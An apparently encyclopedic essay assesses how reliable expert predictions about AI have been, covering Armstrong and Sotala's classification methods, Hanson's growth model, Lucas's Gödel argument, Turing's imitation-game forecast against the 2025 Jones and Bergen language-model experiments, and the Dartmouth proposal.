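# How reliable expert predictions about AI have been, from Turing's test to Searle's Chinese room and after

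## How predictions about AI are classified and made testable

Since 1950, mathematicians, engineers and philosophers have published predictions about artificial intelligence (AI), including what machines will do, when they will do it, and what they will never do. Some predictions give a date, while others are arguments that a particular line of research will fail or that no computer could have a mind. A small body of research examines how many of these claims came true, whether experts did better than outsiders, and whether a careful reader could have told the good predictions from the bad when they appeared.

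The best-qualified predictors have sometimes done badly. In 1955 four researchers, including Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. Ten years later Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, published an attack on the field and predicted that its optimism would fade. Dreyfus turned out to be more accurate, but *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) concluded that, by all reasonable measures, a reader at the time should have trusted the Dartmouth group over him.

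The 2014 study was the second of two. The first, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), analysed 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI, meaning a machine with cognitive performance comparable to a human's. Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kaj Sotala at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Both institutes studied the dangers of advanced AI, which explains the interest in forecasts. A warning that AI will be dangerous is itself a prediction, so anyone deciding whether to heed it needs to know how reliable predictions about AI are. The assessors therefore had a stake in some of the arguments they assessed. Their stated aim was to give other people tools for assessing new predictions, and the first of these tools is a classification.

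### Four types and six methods

Armstrong and colleagues count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction. A statement is falsifiable, in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, if some possible observation would show it to be false. This definition covers much more than predicted dates. For example, the law of conservation of energy predicts the failure of every perpetual motion machine, past and future, without naming a machine or a year. A claim that something will never happen is also a prediction, and a risky one. Armstrong and colleagues quote a Boeing engineer who said nobody would ever build a plane bigger than an airliner that held ten people.

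Predictions about AI can be sorted into four types. A timeline prediction gives a date for some milestone. The engineer Josh Hall, for example, forecast in 2011 that AIs would be replacing scientists and other thinking professions within a decade. A scenario says what will happen if certain circumstances arise. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 1994 that ordinary people will lose their jobs on a massive scale if human-level AI arrives and is cheap to run and easy to copy. A plan says what will happen if somebody carries out a stated course of action. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom mapped out a route to AI that involves scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer. The fourth type, issues and metastatements, covers claims about obstacles to some or all approaches, claims of outright impossibility, and general claims about the field or about AI systems. The physicist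 David Deutsch, for example, wrote in 2012 that AI would need a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge.

These types of prediction fail in different ways. Hall's forecast came due in 2021 and had clearly failed. Hanson's scenario stays untested until somebody builds the cheap, copyable AI, and mass unemployment from any other cause has no bearing on it. A plan cannot fail if nobody attempts it. Deutsch's claim would be refuted if someone built an AI using only the epistemology of 2012, but another year without AI does little to confirm it, since AI might be late for other reasons.

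While the type records what somebody claimed, the method records how they arrived at it. The two studies list six methods:

- A causal model explains why an outcome follows from given facts, as physics derives the final state of a system from its momentum, energy and charge.
- A non-causal model only extends an observed trend. The standard example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, which anyone can project forward without knowing what drives it.
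- The outside view predicts a case from how a group of supposedly similar cases turned out. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, seeing exponential growth in transistor counts, disk sizes and network capacity, put AI in the same group and expected the same curve.
- A philosophical argument reasons from concepts, either to an impossibility or to a problem that the builders of AI will have to solve.
- Expert judgement is the trained but partly unexplained opinion that fills the gaps in an argument.
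- Non-expert judgement fills the same gaps without the training. Chief executives and physicists count as non-experts when they talk about AI, however good they are at their own work.

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala wrote about expert and non-expert "authority", but the later study uses "judgement" instead. "Judgement" is the better word because its quality depends heavily on the task, whereas authority belongs to a person.

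Any type of prediction can be combined with any method, and one text can contain several of each. The 2014 study covers the Dartmouth proposal, Dreyfus's critique and three other cases. John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is a thought experiment against the idea that running a program amounts to understanding. Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) made forecasts spanning a century. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that AI systems of very different designs would develop the same potentially dangerous drives. Armstrong and colleagues labelled the five cases as follows.

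| Case | Type | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal | Plan | Expert judgement, outside view |
| Dreyfus | Issues and metastatements | Outside view, non-expert judgement, philosophical arguments |
| Searle | Issues and metastatements, scenario | Philosophical arguments, expert judgement |
| Kurzweil | Timelines, scenarios | Expert judgement, causal and non-causal models, indirect philosophical arguments |
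| Omohundro | Issues and metastatements | Philosophical arguments, expert judgement |

The Dartmouth organisers and Dreyfus both used the outside view but reached opposite conclusions. The organisers had solved hard technical problems before and saw intelligence as another one. Dreyfus compared AI projects with one another and saw a run of early successes that each led to a stall. Once an assessor has classified both predictions as outside views, the next step is to examine why each side thought its cases belonged together.

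The type of prediction determines what an assessor checks. A timeline prediction needs a milestone clear enough for two people to agree on whether it has been reached. For a causal model, the assessor examines the assumptions. For the outside view, the assessor examines how cases were grouped, which predictors seldom justify. A philosophical argument usually has unstated premises, which the assessor needs to identify. If a prediction relies mainly on expert judgement, the assessor checks whether the expert has a good track record and whether the task is one that experts do well. A non-expert's prediction is assessed on its argument alone.

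### Extracting a claim and exposing its assumptions

Many texts about AI contain no testable statement, so the assessor has to extract one. This work ranges from clarifying a vague term to reconstructing what a philosopher's argument would mean in practice. When the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote of an "Omega point" around 2040, the assessor had to read the paper closely to determine what would count as one.

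Philosophical arguments take more effort to turn into testable predictions. Armstrong and Sotala try the method on Thomas Nagel's essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), in which Nagel argued that bats have experiences that humans can never grasp. They draw a test from this seemingly untestable claim by supposing that someone raised a bat's intelligence and worked out a common language with it. On Nagel's view, the conversation would at some point reach an impasse, with neither side able to convey what its experience is like. This is an extracted prediction, a testable claim that an assessor draws out of an argument whose author may not have intended one. Nagel might reject the prediction, but Armstrong and Sotala do not regard that as fatal, since the reasons for believing the argument can also be reasons for believing the prediction.

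Extracting a testable prediction from an argument tends to narrow the claim. The computer scientist Bruce Edmonds used a set of mathematical results known as the "no free lunch" theorems to show that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible circumstance. His result still allows for a program that beats every human in every situation humans will ever meet, which is all that most people hope or fear from AI. So although the theorem holds and may seem at first to rule out AI, it hardly limits how AI could develop.

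An assessor can cheat when extracting a testable claim from an argument, by exaggerating the claim to make it easier to refute or narrowing it to make it easier to defend. Arthur Schopenhauer's satirical manual on winning arguments opens by recommending the first trick for an opponent's claims and the second for one's own. Armstrong and colleagues cite Schopenhauer as a warning and tell assessors to look for the most reasonable falsifiable version of the argument before considering whether it is true.

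Once the conclusion is testable, the assessor examines the premises, especially the unstated ones. Experts on AI often argue past each other because each relies on a premise they have not stated, and bystanders then pick a side by taste or by admiration for one of the speakers. Writing down the missing premise narrows the dispute to that premise and makes it clearer whose expertise is relevant. The predictor need not have been conscious of the premise. Armstrong and Sotala admit that this process is more an art than a science. They recommend stopping when most of the parties agree that the listed assumptions are what they really disagree about, because a determined critic can keep finding assumptions until the prediction becomes a hundred pages of special cases.

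### The counterfactual resiliency check

Non-causal models are hard to analyze this way because a trend alone has few premises to examine. Critics can say little more than that such a model feels wrong. Armstrong therefore proposed the counterfactual resiliency check, which tests whether a model would still have held if history had gone slightly differently.

Armstrong (2012), in the blog post *Non-causal models*, describes two ways to test a model that derives a prediction P from past trends T. The assessor can imagine a plausible history in which T differs, and therefore P does too, but the actual outcome O stays the same. Or the assessor can keep T and P and imagine a history with a different O. If either is easy to do, T does not determine O, and the model is probably wrong.

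Armstrong's toy example is a man who believes that Western world domination was bound to arrive four centuries after Martin Luther's theses of 1517. An asteroid strike in the English Channel would have prevented that domination without changing the theses. Or a monk like Luther might have appeared in 1217 and been burned at the stake, with the rest of European history unchanged. By the man's rule, the West would then have been due to dominate the world in 1617. The man will reply that he was assuming printing presses, a literate public and no asteroids. Armstrong welcomes this reply because it states the man's assumptions.

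The serious target was Hanson's theory of economic history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world economic output covering two million years. Three periods of steady exponential growth described the data well. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Hanson joined successive periods with the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where x and y are the outputs of the old and new modes of growth. When a is 1, the two outputs add up. A larger a makes the switch more sudden, and a value near zero makes it very slow. The fitted value of a was 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry.

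The forecast comes from the ratios between the doubling times. Output doubled about 246 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 144 times faster again under industry. If a fourth mode speeds up growth by a similar factor, the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, or roughly 329 weeks, would fall to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson thought that anyone who took the model seriously should consider such a change likely within a century, and he mentioned computers replacing most human labour as a possible cause. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, he wrote more cautiously that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode.

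Armstrong found it easy to imagine alternative histories that undermine this model. A different climate could have confined people to hunting for far longer, and better wild crops could have brought farming forward. The ancient Greeks, who had simple steam engines, might have begun an industrial revolution. Each change would alter the growth record, and therefore the predicted date, without obviously making AI easier or harder to build. AI's actual arrival date could also change while the growth record stayed the same. If humans had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might be easy to preserve and slice, and engineers might have been running simulated brains by the 1970s.

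Much of Hanson's reply was already in his paper. He wrote there that describing history with three curves means treating nearly all other large changes as "mostly irrelevant" or "largely predetermined" by the forces of growth. Armstrong and Sotala presented almost the same two options as a hidden assumption. In their example, a defender of Hanson's model must hold that Protestantism was either inevitable or inessential to the industrial revolution. The check did find the right premise in this case, though Hanson had stated it openly.

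Readers of the blog post disputed the history too. One pointed out that after a couple of million years of hunting and gathering, people invented farming independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years, which seemed unlikely to be an accident. Another answered that the last ice age had just ended, so climate may have determined when farming began after all. The check was meant to prompt such arguments about the causes of farming, but this also means that its verdict can be no more reliable than the assessor's knowledge of prehistory.

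Moore's law fared much better. Armstrong imagined an early bankruptcy for Intel, a shortage of silicon, and a world in which nobody discovered photolithography, the technique for printing circuits onto chips. None of these would clearly have ended the doubling. The two studies conclude that the law depends on little more than a market economy and the absence of a great catastrophe. *Non-causal models* acknowledges that some small change might well derail Moore's law, but nobody knows which, because nobody is sure why the law holds. A trend can therefore pass the check because it is robust, or because its causes are so obscure that the assessor cannot think what to alter. One reader attributed the contrast more simply to the number of repetitions, about 25 for Moore's law and four for Hanson's pattern. Armstrong called the method informal and subjective.

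Hanson ran a simpler test himself, refitting his curves using only data up to 1900 and comparing the results with the twentieth century. A variant that added four exponentials implied that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred three-mode version implied only 22-fold growth, because it placed the full arrival of industry around 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the model was less reliable about timing than about growth rates, but timing is what a forecaster of AI would want from it. When he assumed that the industrial mode would last through as many doublings of output as farming or hunting had, the next transition came out at 1976 or 1996, and both years had passed by the time he revised the paper in 2000. Other ways of counting gave dates between 2067 and 2120. This spread is a clearer reason not to use the model to predict when AI will arrive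 than the imagined Greek factory is.

### Judging a prediction by what its author could know

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was foreseeable. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it experimentally in 1975. People also falsely remember having predicted the outcome correctly. Armstrong and colleagues draw two rules from this. An assessor should judge a prediction only on the knowledge available when it was made. The assessor should also read only the original text and ignore the author's later clarifications, because the author has seen the result by then.

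Under these rules, a prediction is judged separately on whether it was reasonable and whether it came true. The Dartmouth proposal does well on the first criterion but badly on the second. It was reasonable because in 1955 computers were already doing mathematical work that had seemed to require highly skilled people, and nobody had yet learned that parsing an English sentence would be harder. Combining the two judgements would make the organisers look naive and Dreyfus look wise, and would hide the question of why sensible people believed the wrong side.

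### A worked example from Gödel's theorem

The tools for classifying predictions and making them testable can be applied to difficult arguments, such as one by the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), he claimed that a theorem of mathematical logic proves that minds cannot be explained as machines.

The theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of starting formulae, called axioms, and rules for deriving further formulae from them. Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent system strong enough for simple arithmetic contains a formula, call it G, which in effect states, "This formula is unprovable in the system." If the system could prove G, then G would be false, and the system would have proved a falsehood, which on Lucas's account a consistent system never does. So the system cannot prove G, and since that is what G states, G is true.

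Lucas then argued that a machine has a finite number of parts, so it has a definite number of kinds of operation and of built-in starting assumptions. Someone with enough paper could write the operations as rules and the assumptions as axioms, and everything the machine could produce as true would be a theorem of the resulting system. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, its system contains a G, which the machine cannot produce as true but which a person following Gödel's reasoning can see to be true. Adding G to the axioms does not help, because the enlarged machine has a new G. Adding a routine that generates such formulae for ever does not help either.

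He thought this proved only that engineers could never build a single machine that simulated all human mental behaviour. They might one day simulate any given piece of it, and do it better than people. He compared this with the fact that for any number there is a greater one, but no number is greater than every number. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* says that a successful argument of this kind would refute the view that a machine with human cognitive abilities could be built, even in principle. Critics have raised many objections to the argument.

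Lucas's claim is one of impossibility, so it is classified with issues and metastatements. It rests on philosophical argument, supported by Lucas's own judgement at the contested steps. Armstrong and colleagues could not see how to test it, because they thought it set no limit on how well an intelligent machine might perform. Strictly, it does set one, since each machine fails on its own G, but Lucas himself accepted that this question is trivial. They therefore looked for the intuition behind the argument, which they took to be that sentences like G will cause real difficulties for anyone building an AI. From this they extracted the prediction "Self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs."

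Armstrong and colleagues next conclude that Lucas must be tacitly assuming that a real program is more like a logically omniscient formal system than like a person. A logically omniscient reasoner instantly proves everything that follows from its axioms, which no human or program on a real computer can do. People also contradict themselves without their reasoning collapsing. If a real program is more like a person, then a proof about formal systems does not obviously separate programs from people.

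This diagnosis is about half right when checked against Lucas's 1961 paper. A running program need not confine itself to what a consistent system can prove. It could guess and revise, as people do. Lucas considered this and answered that guessing by rule only adds rules, to which Gödel's method applies again, and that guessing at random doesn't imitate intelligence. But his argument doesn't require a machine that proves everything instantly. He asked what a machine performing one operation after another could prove given enough time, provided it did not wear out, and such a machine can never prove G.

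Lucas had also addressed the point about human inconsistency. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines, to which the theorem does not apply. Lucas replied that human contradictions are more like malfunctions, because people drop them once they notice them, and that people are therefore fallible rather than inconsistent. A more promising objection is that a person can know G is true only by knowing that the machine is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out proving this within the system. Lucas held that a mind may properly assert its own consistency on informal grounds, but anyone who rejects that step can reject his conclusion without raising logical omniscience.

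Reducing Lucas's argument to a claim about self-reference leaves out most of it. He was arguing about how minds can be explained, and he allowed that somebody might assemble a system of valves and relays so complicated that it came to have a mind of its own. He said such a system would no longer count as a machine in the relevant sense, so a laboratory that produced a human-level AI would not have refuted him on his own terms. Both studies report him as arguing that AI is impossible, which is stronger than what he wrote.

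The extracted prediction is therefore logically independent of the original. Programmers could struggle with self-reference for centuries even if minds are machines, or have no trouble with it even if Lucas was right. The wording has some basis in his paper, which calls self-reference the essence of Gödel's formula and says that asking a machine such a question is asking it to be self-conscious. But he took this to mark a difference between conscious beings and machines, not a technical obstacle for programmers. The new claim is also hard to falsify, even though falsifiability was supposed to be its advantage. It has no date, and nobody has specified how to tell a problem with self-reference from the ordinary difficulty of writing software.

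### Overlapping labels and the assessor's choices

The scheme's inventors say that its categories overlap and that others may adapt it or drop it. This matters because assessors use the categories to choose a test as well as to describe a prediction. Kurzweil, for example, proposed a "law of accelerating returns", which holds that biological evolution, technology and computing are all part of one accelerating process. *Non-causal models* treats this law as a non-causal model, but both studies call it causal, the later one because Kurzweil meant to explain the acceleration and not merely record it. The 2014 study still applies the counterfactual check to the law, although Armstrong devised that check for non-causal models.

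Classifying the Dartmouth proposal differently can even change how much reason there was to doubt it. When Armstrong presented the case online, in *AI prediction case study 1*, a reader objected that the proposal was less a prediction than a project estimate, with staff numbers and a deadline. The reader thought it should be compared with other ambitious projects, such as Japan's failed Fifth Generation computer programme, and that estimates people have fitted to a budget deserve little trust. If so, a sceptic in 1955 had better grounds for doubt than the 2014 study allows. However, that sceptic could not have cited the Japanese programme, which began in the 1980s. The reader also named the Manhattan Project, which a sceptic in 1955 would have known about, but that project had succeeded.

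Extracting a prediction takes more judgement than labelling one. Two years before they used the wording about "a problem", Armstrong and Sotala summarised Lucas's point as "self reference will be an issue with advanced AI" and added that programmers would have to deal with it somehow. In that version somebody builds the AI and copes with the difficulty, while the later version leaves open whether anybody copes. If the same two authors can draw different claims from one paper, assessors with opposite sympathies could differ much more.

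Hindsight can also influence, perhaps unnoticed, which claim an assessor extracts from a text, even if the assessor ignores later events when judging that claim. Armstrong and colleagues extracted two predictions from Searle's 1980 paper. The first was that symbolic AI, which programs explicit symbols and rules, would not succeed, and they scored it as correct. Symbolic AI was the dominant approach when Searle wrote, but by their own account it had been in decline since the 1980s, so they knew the outcome before they worded the prediction. The second was that a project using brain-like components would be more likely to succeed than one that only copies what the mind does, and they marked it as too early to judge. The second prediction is a fairer test because they could not know the outcome when they worded it.

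## Turing's 1950 forecast of the imitation game

Alan Turing's forecast needs much less reconstruction than the arguments of Lucas or Searle, because he put numbers in it. Turing, a British mathematician, had worked out in 1936 what a general-purpose computer could do in principle. By 1950 he was at Manchester University, which had one of the first working computers. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a question about a game.

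In the first version of the imitation game, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later in the paper he gave the woman's part to a man. People who run the game today usually set a machine against a human of either sex, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The interrogator can ask about poetry, chess, arithmetic or nearly anything else, but cannot see or hear the players or demand a practical demonstration.

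### What Turing forecast

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing wrote that he believed people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 "in about fifty years' time" to play the imitation game well. They would play it so well that, after five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would "not have more than 70 per cent chance of making the right identification". He also believed that by the end of the century, language and opinion would have changed enough for a person to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

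Turing forecast that the machine would fool interrogators at least three times in ten. Interrogators who guessed at random would be wrong half the time, so he expected people to keep doing better than chance. His forecast was much weaker than a claim that nobody could tell the machine from a human.

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view, and wrote that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. Meanwhile, he calculated that since he could write about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might produce the 10^9 digits if they threw nothing away. The arithmetic is right, but Turing assumed the fifty years rather than deriving it. With 120 programmers, the same calculation would give 1975. The date therefore rests on his expert judgement, and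 he described such beliefs as conjectures that might suggest useful research.

### How it became "30% by 2000"

Later writers shortened the forecast. Encyclopedia Britannica's *Turing Test* keeps the 70 per cent and the five minutes but replaces "about fifty years" with "by the year 2000" and omits the storage figure. In the 2014 study, Armstrong and colleagues describe the forecast as a 30 per cent pass rate by 2000 in their introduction, and simply as an AI passing the test by 2000 in their list of example timeline predictions.

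The first of these versions leaves out the average interrogator and the five-minute limit, two conditions that make the machine's task easier. The second also leaves out the rate, and so makes Turing's claim sound much bolder than it was.

The phrase "pass rate" also suggests that Turing set 30 per cent as the pass mark, which scholars dispute. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes several rival scoring rules. Some accounts treat the 1950 forecast as the rule. Others require the machine to do better than chance at convincing the interrogator that it is the human. A third approach compares the interrogator's accuracy with accuracy in the game between a man and a woman. This is closest to the question Turing asked when he introduced the game, but it requires running the game with men and women as well as with the machine. Turing gave the number he expected, so the forecast can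 be scored without deciding whether reaching that number counts as a pass.

### Programs around 2000

Programs had not met Turing's performance forecast by its date. The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for conversational programs that was something like Turing's experiment, began in 1991. ALICE, which won its award for the most humanlike program in 2000 and 2001, matched the judge's words against stored patterns, much as chatbots had done in the 1960s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the contest's entrants had come nowhere near the standard Turing envisaged, and he would have been disappointed. French (2000), in *The Turing Test*, reviewed fifty years of debate about Turing's 1950 paper and found that the optimism of the 1960s had given way to a recognition of "immense difficulties" ahead.

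### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program had passed the Turing test for the first time. The program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. In five-minute conversations at the Royal Society in London, it convinced 33 per cent of the judges that it was human. The organisers' pass mark was 30 per cent.

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, denied that the program had passed and attributed the claim to media hype. A common complaint was that the persona excused the program's poor English and gaps in knowledge. Turing would not have objected to this, since he said on the radio in 1952 that the machine could use all sorts of tricks to seem more human. Proudfoot takes this to include posing as a foreigner with a limited grasp of local culture. The complaint about the pass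 mark is stronger, because two thirds of the judges still identified the machine.

By the literal terms of Turing's 1950 wording, though, 33 per cent is enough. If the judges were average interrogators, the performance forecast came true fourteen years late, but only narrowly. Had one fewer of the thirty judges believed they were talking to a Ukrainian boy, the figure would have been exactly 30 per cent.

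### The 2025 experiments

Jones and Bergen (2025), two cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, provided much better evidence in the preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They ran the game with all three players and registered their hypotheses in advance. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates from their university and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a human and a machine for up to five minutes, then chose which one was the human. A typical game had eight messages and lasted a little over four minutes. The analysis covered 1,023 games.

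Three of the machines, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, were large language models, which learn to produce language from enormous amounts of text. The fourth was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows fixed rules. Jones and Bergen included it to check that the interrogators were paying attention.

All the language models had instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with some recent news and the rules of the game. In some games GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also had the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words, leaves out apostrophes and doesn't know much about the world. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human.

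| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Turing's forecast corresponds to 30 per cent in this table. With the persona, both models easily exceeded that figure. Without it, they exceeded it among the Prolific workers but not among the undergraduates, who could ask about things that students on the same campus would know. Jones and Bergen had chosen the persona after trying five sets of instructions and seven models, so the results are for a hand-picked combination. Selecting the combination this way is fair to Turing because he forecast what it would be *possible* to program.

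Turing's performance forecast had therefore come true by 2025 at the latest, about 25 years after the date he gave and four years before Ray Kurzweil's later forecast of 2029. The change was recent. In two other three-party studies that Jones and Bergen cite, published in 2025 but using older language models, interrogators identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time. In Jones and Bergen's own earlier and easier test, interrogators talked to only one partner and judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time.

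Their claim that two models passed the test needs more caution than the claim that the models beat 30 per cent. They counted a model as passing if its rate was not significantly below 50 per cent. LLaMa passed among the undergraduates with 45 per cent, but a true rate of 40 per cent could easily have produced that figure in 108 games. ELIZA's low scores show that the interrogators could recognise a bad imitation, but not that they would have noticed a slightly imperfect one.

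GPT-4.5 has the opposite problem. Jones and Bergen describe the test as one of indistinguishability, and a perfect imitation would win half its games. GPT-4.5 with the persona won 73 per cent. Interrogators would have been right 73 per cent of the time if they had reversed every verdict, so the machine's messages differed in some way from the humans'. The interrogators noticed the difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The persona, a bored teenager, apparently fitted their idea of a human being better than the real participants did.

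Among the Prolific workers, ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, scored only three points below Turing's mark of 30 per cent, and with 73 games its true rate could have been above it. Many of the people who judged ELIZA to be human did so because it was sarcastic or rude and they thought an AI would not be. Interrogators in 2000 had little experience of polite, well-informed chatbots and would have had less reason to expect good manners from an AI, so the same program might not have come as close to Turing's mark then.

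### The hardware forecast

Turing defined storage capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in, or the number of bits it holds. The 10^9 bits in his forecast equal 125 megabytes. The Manchester computer held about 165,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes, so he assumed roughly a 6,000-fold increase. He thought 10^7 bits were already feasible in 1950.

The hardware Turing forecast was available by 2000, with plenty to spare. An ordinary home computer by then had a hard disk of several gigabytes. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges writes in *The Turing Test, 1950*, part of The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, that miniaturisation went far beyond what Turing had imagined.

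Turing also thought that 10^9 bits would be *enough*, and that computers probably did not need to get any faster. He considered the difficulty "mainly one of programming". The models of 2025 do not support this view. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Even at one byte each, they take up more than 3,000 times the storage Turing allowed, and the model uses all of them for every word or part of a word it produces. A much smaller program might still be able to play as well. But anyone in 2000 who relied on the forecast would have concluded that the hardware was ready and only the right program was missing.

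Turing's prediction about method was more accurate. He estimated that sixty people would need fifty years to write the program by hand, so he proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it. He expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was happening inside it. Language models also get their abilities from training, although on far more text than any child reads.

### "At least 100 years"

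Turing gave a much later date in January 1952. *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952) was a BBC radio discussion of the test between Turing, the philosopher Braithwaite, the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. In this version, a jury of people who are not experts on machines questions a series of hidden partners, some human and some not, and the machine has to fool a considerable proportion of the jury. Newman supposed it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with "no questions barred", and Turing replied that it would be at least 100 years.

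Proudfoot argues in IEEE Spectrum that this shows it is a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass around 2000. She is right that he never forecast a full pass by then. In 1950 he expected interrogators to be right no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes, whereas Newman's question had no time limit and seems to have been about a serious contest. Both statements can be true, but they are harder to reconcile than these differences suggest, because the 1950 game also barred hardly any questions, and a machine that fools people three times in ten surely stands *some* chance.

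Turing may have become more cautious. A BBC producer who met him in 1950 reported that he was reluctant to talk along the lines of his paper and suspected that it had been badly received. The evidence is too limited to say whether this explains the later date.

The rule against later clarifications would exclude the 1952 broadcast from any scoring of the 1950 forecast. But the broadcast is still good evidence of how uncertain Turing was, because he had not seen the outcome when he gave it. Jack Copeland notes in his introduction to Turing's paper that the text was unpublished until 1999, so few people could have used it before then. By that time, people had long associated Turing with the year 2000.

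The 1952 estimate is a separate prediction, which fails if a machine stands a chance under those conditions before 2052. Jones and Bergen's interrogators could ask whatever they liked, and on that basis Turing's 1950 forecast was 25 years too early and his 1952 estimate at least 27 years too late. But the interrogators had only five minutes. Jones and Bergen suggest longer games, expert interrogators and rewards for correct answers as harder tests, and success at those would be clearer evidence against the hundred-year estimate.

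### Speaking of machines thinking

The forecast about educated opinion is the hardest part to judge. A poll is the obvious way to find out what educated people believed in 2000, but Turing began his paper by calling it absurd to settle whether machines think with a Gallup poll. His wording is also open to different readings. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, in The New Atlantis, applies the forecast to the general public, though Turing wrote of "general educated opinion". It is also unclear whether casual speech counts, since people have long said that a slow computer is "thinking" without anybody objecting.

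Turing expected opinion to change as well as the use of words, so he presumably meant that people would say seriously that machines think. On that reading the forecast failed, because anyone who said so in 2000 could expect an argument. Searle had been objecting since 1980 that behaviour does not show understanding, and philosophers were still divided over it. Jones and Bergen cite a 2009 count of more than 800 separate claims and counter-arguments about whether a machine could pass the test and what passing would mean.

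Turing had expected opinion about machine thinking to change at about the same time as machines learned to play the imitation game well. In 2025 Jones and Bergen reported that a machine had reached the performance he forecast, but they concluded that the test fundamentally measures how humanlike a machine is and does not measure intelligence directly. Their interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, whereas Turing's own sample questions had asked for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move.

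Skill or knowledge can now reveal that a player is a machine. One of the reasons that most often led interrogators to the right answer was that the human had not known something. Turing partly anticipated this, since he expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. In his sample dialogue, the player takes thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and gets 105621, which is 100 too low. But he treated such mistakes as a minor precaution, whereas in 2025 giving GPT-4.5 a persona with little knowledge and no apostrophes doubled its success rate.

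Jefferson, the neurosurgeon, said in 1949 that he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet from thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing hoped that a long enough conversation about the sonnet would persuade him, but five minutes of small talk with a program posing as a teenager probably would not have.

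## The Dartmouth proposal and the forecasts of AI's founders

Five years after Turing's paper appeared, four American researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of work on intelligent machines. John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, had the idea, and Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories signed the proposal with him. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave the field its name and asked for $13,500 to bring ten people together for two months. The text is more careful than the heading Armstrong and colleagues gave their account of it, "In the beginning, Dartmouth created the AI and the hype".

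### What the organisers promised

The Dartmouth organisers conjectured that every feature of intelligence, including learning, can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. On that basis, they planned to try to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve kinds of problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully selected group could make a "significant advance" in "one or more" of these problems by working together for a summer.

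The conjecture has no deadline, and only the sentence about a significant advance gives a date. The organisers announced an attempt without promising that it would succeed. They then listed seven topics, including programming a computer to use language, arranging artificial neurons to form concepts, and measuring how efficient a calculation is. They mostly described these as open problems with partial results or none.

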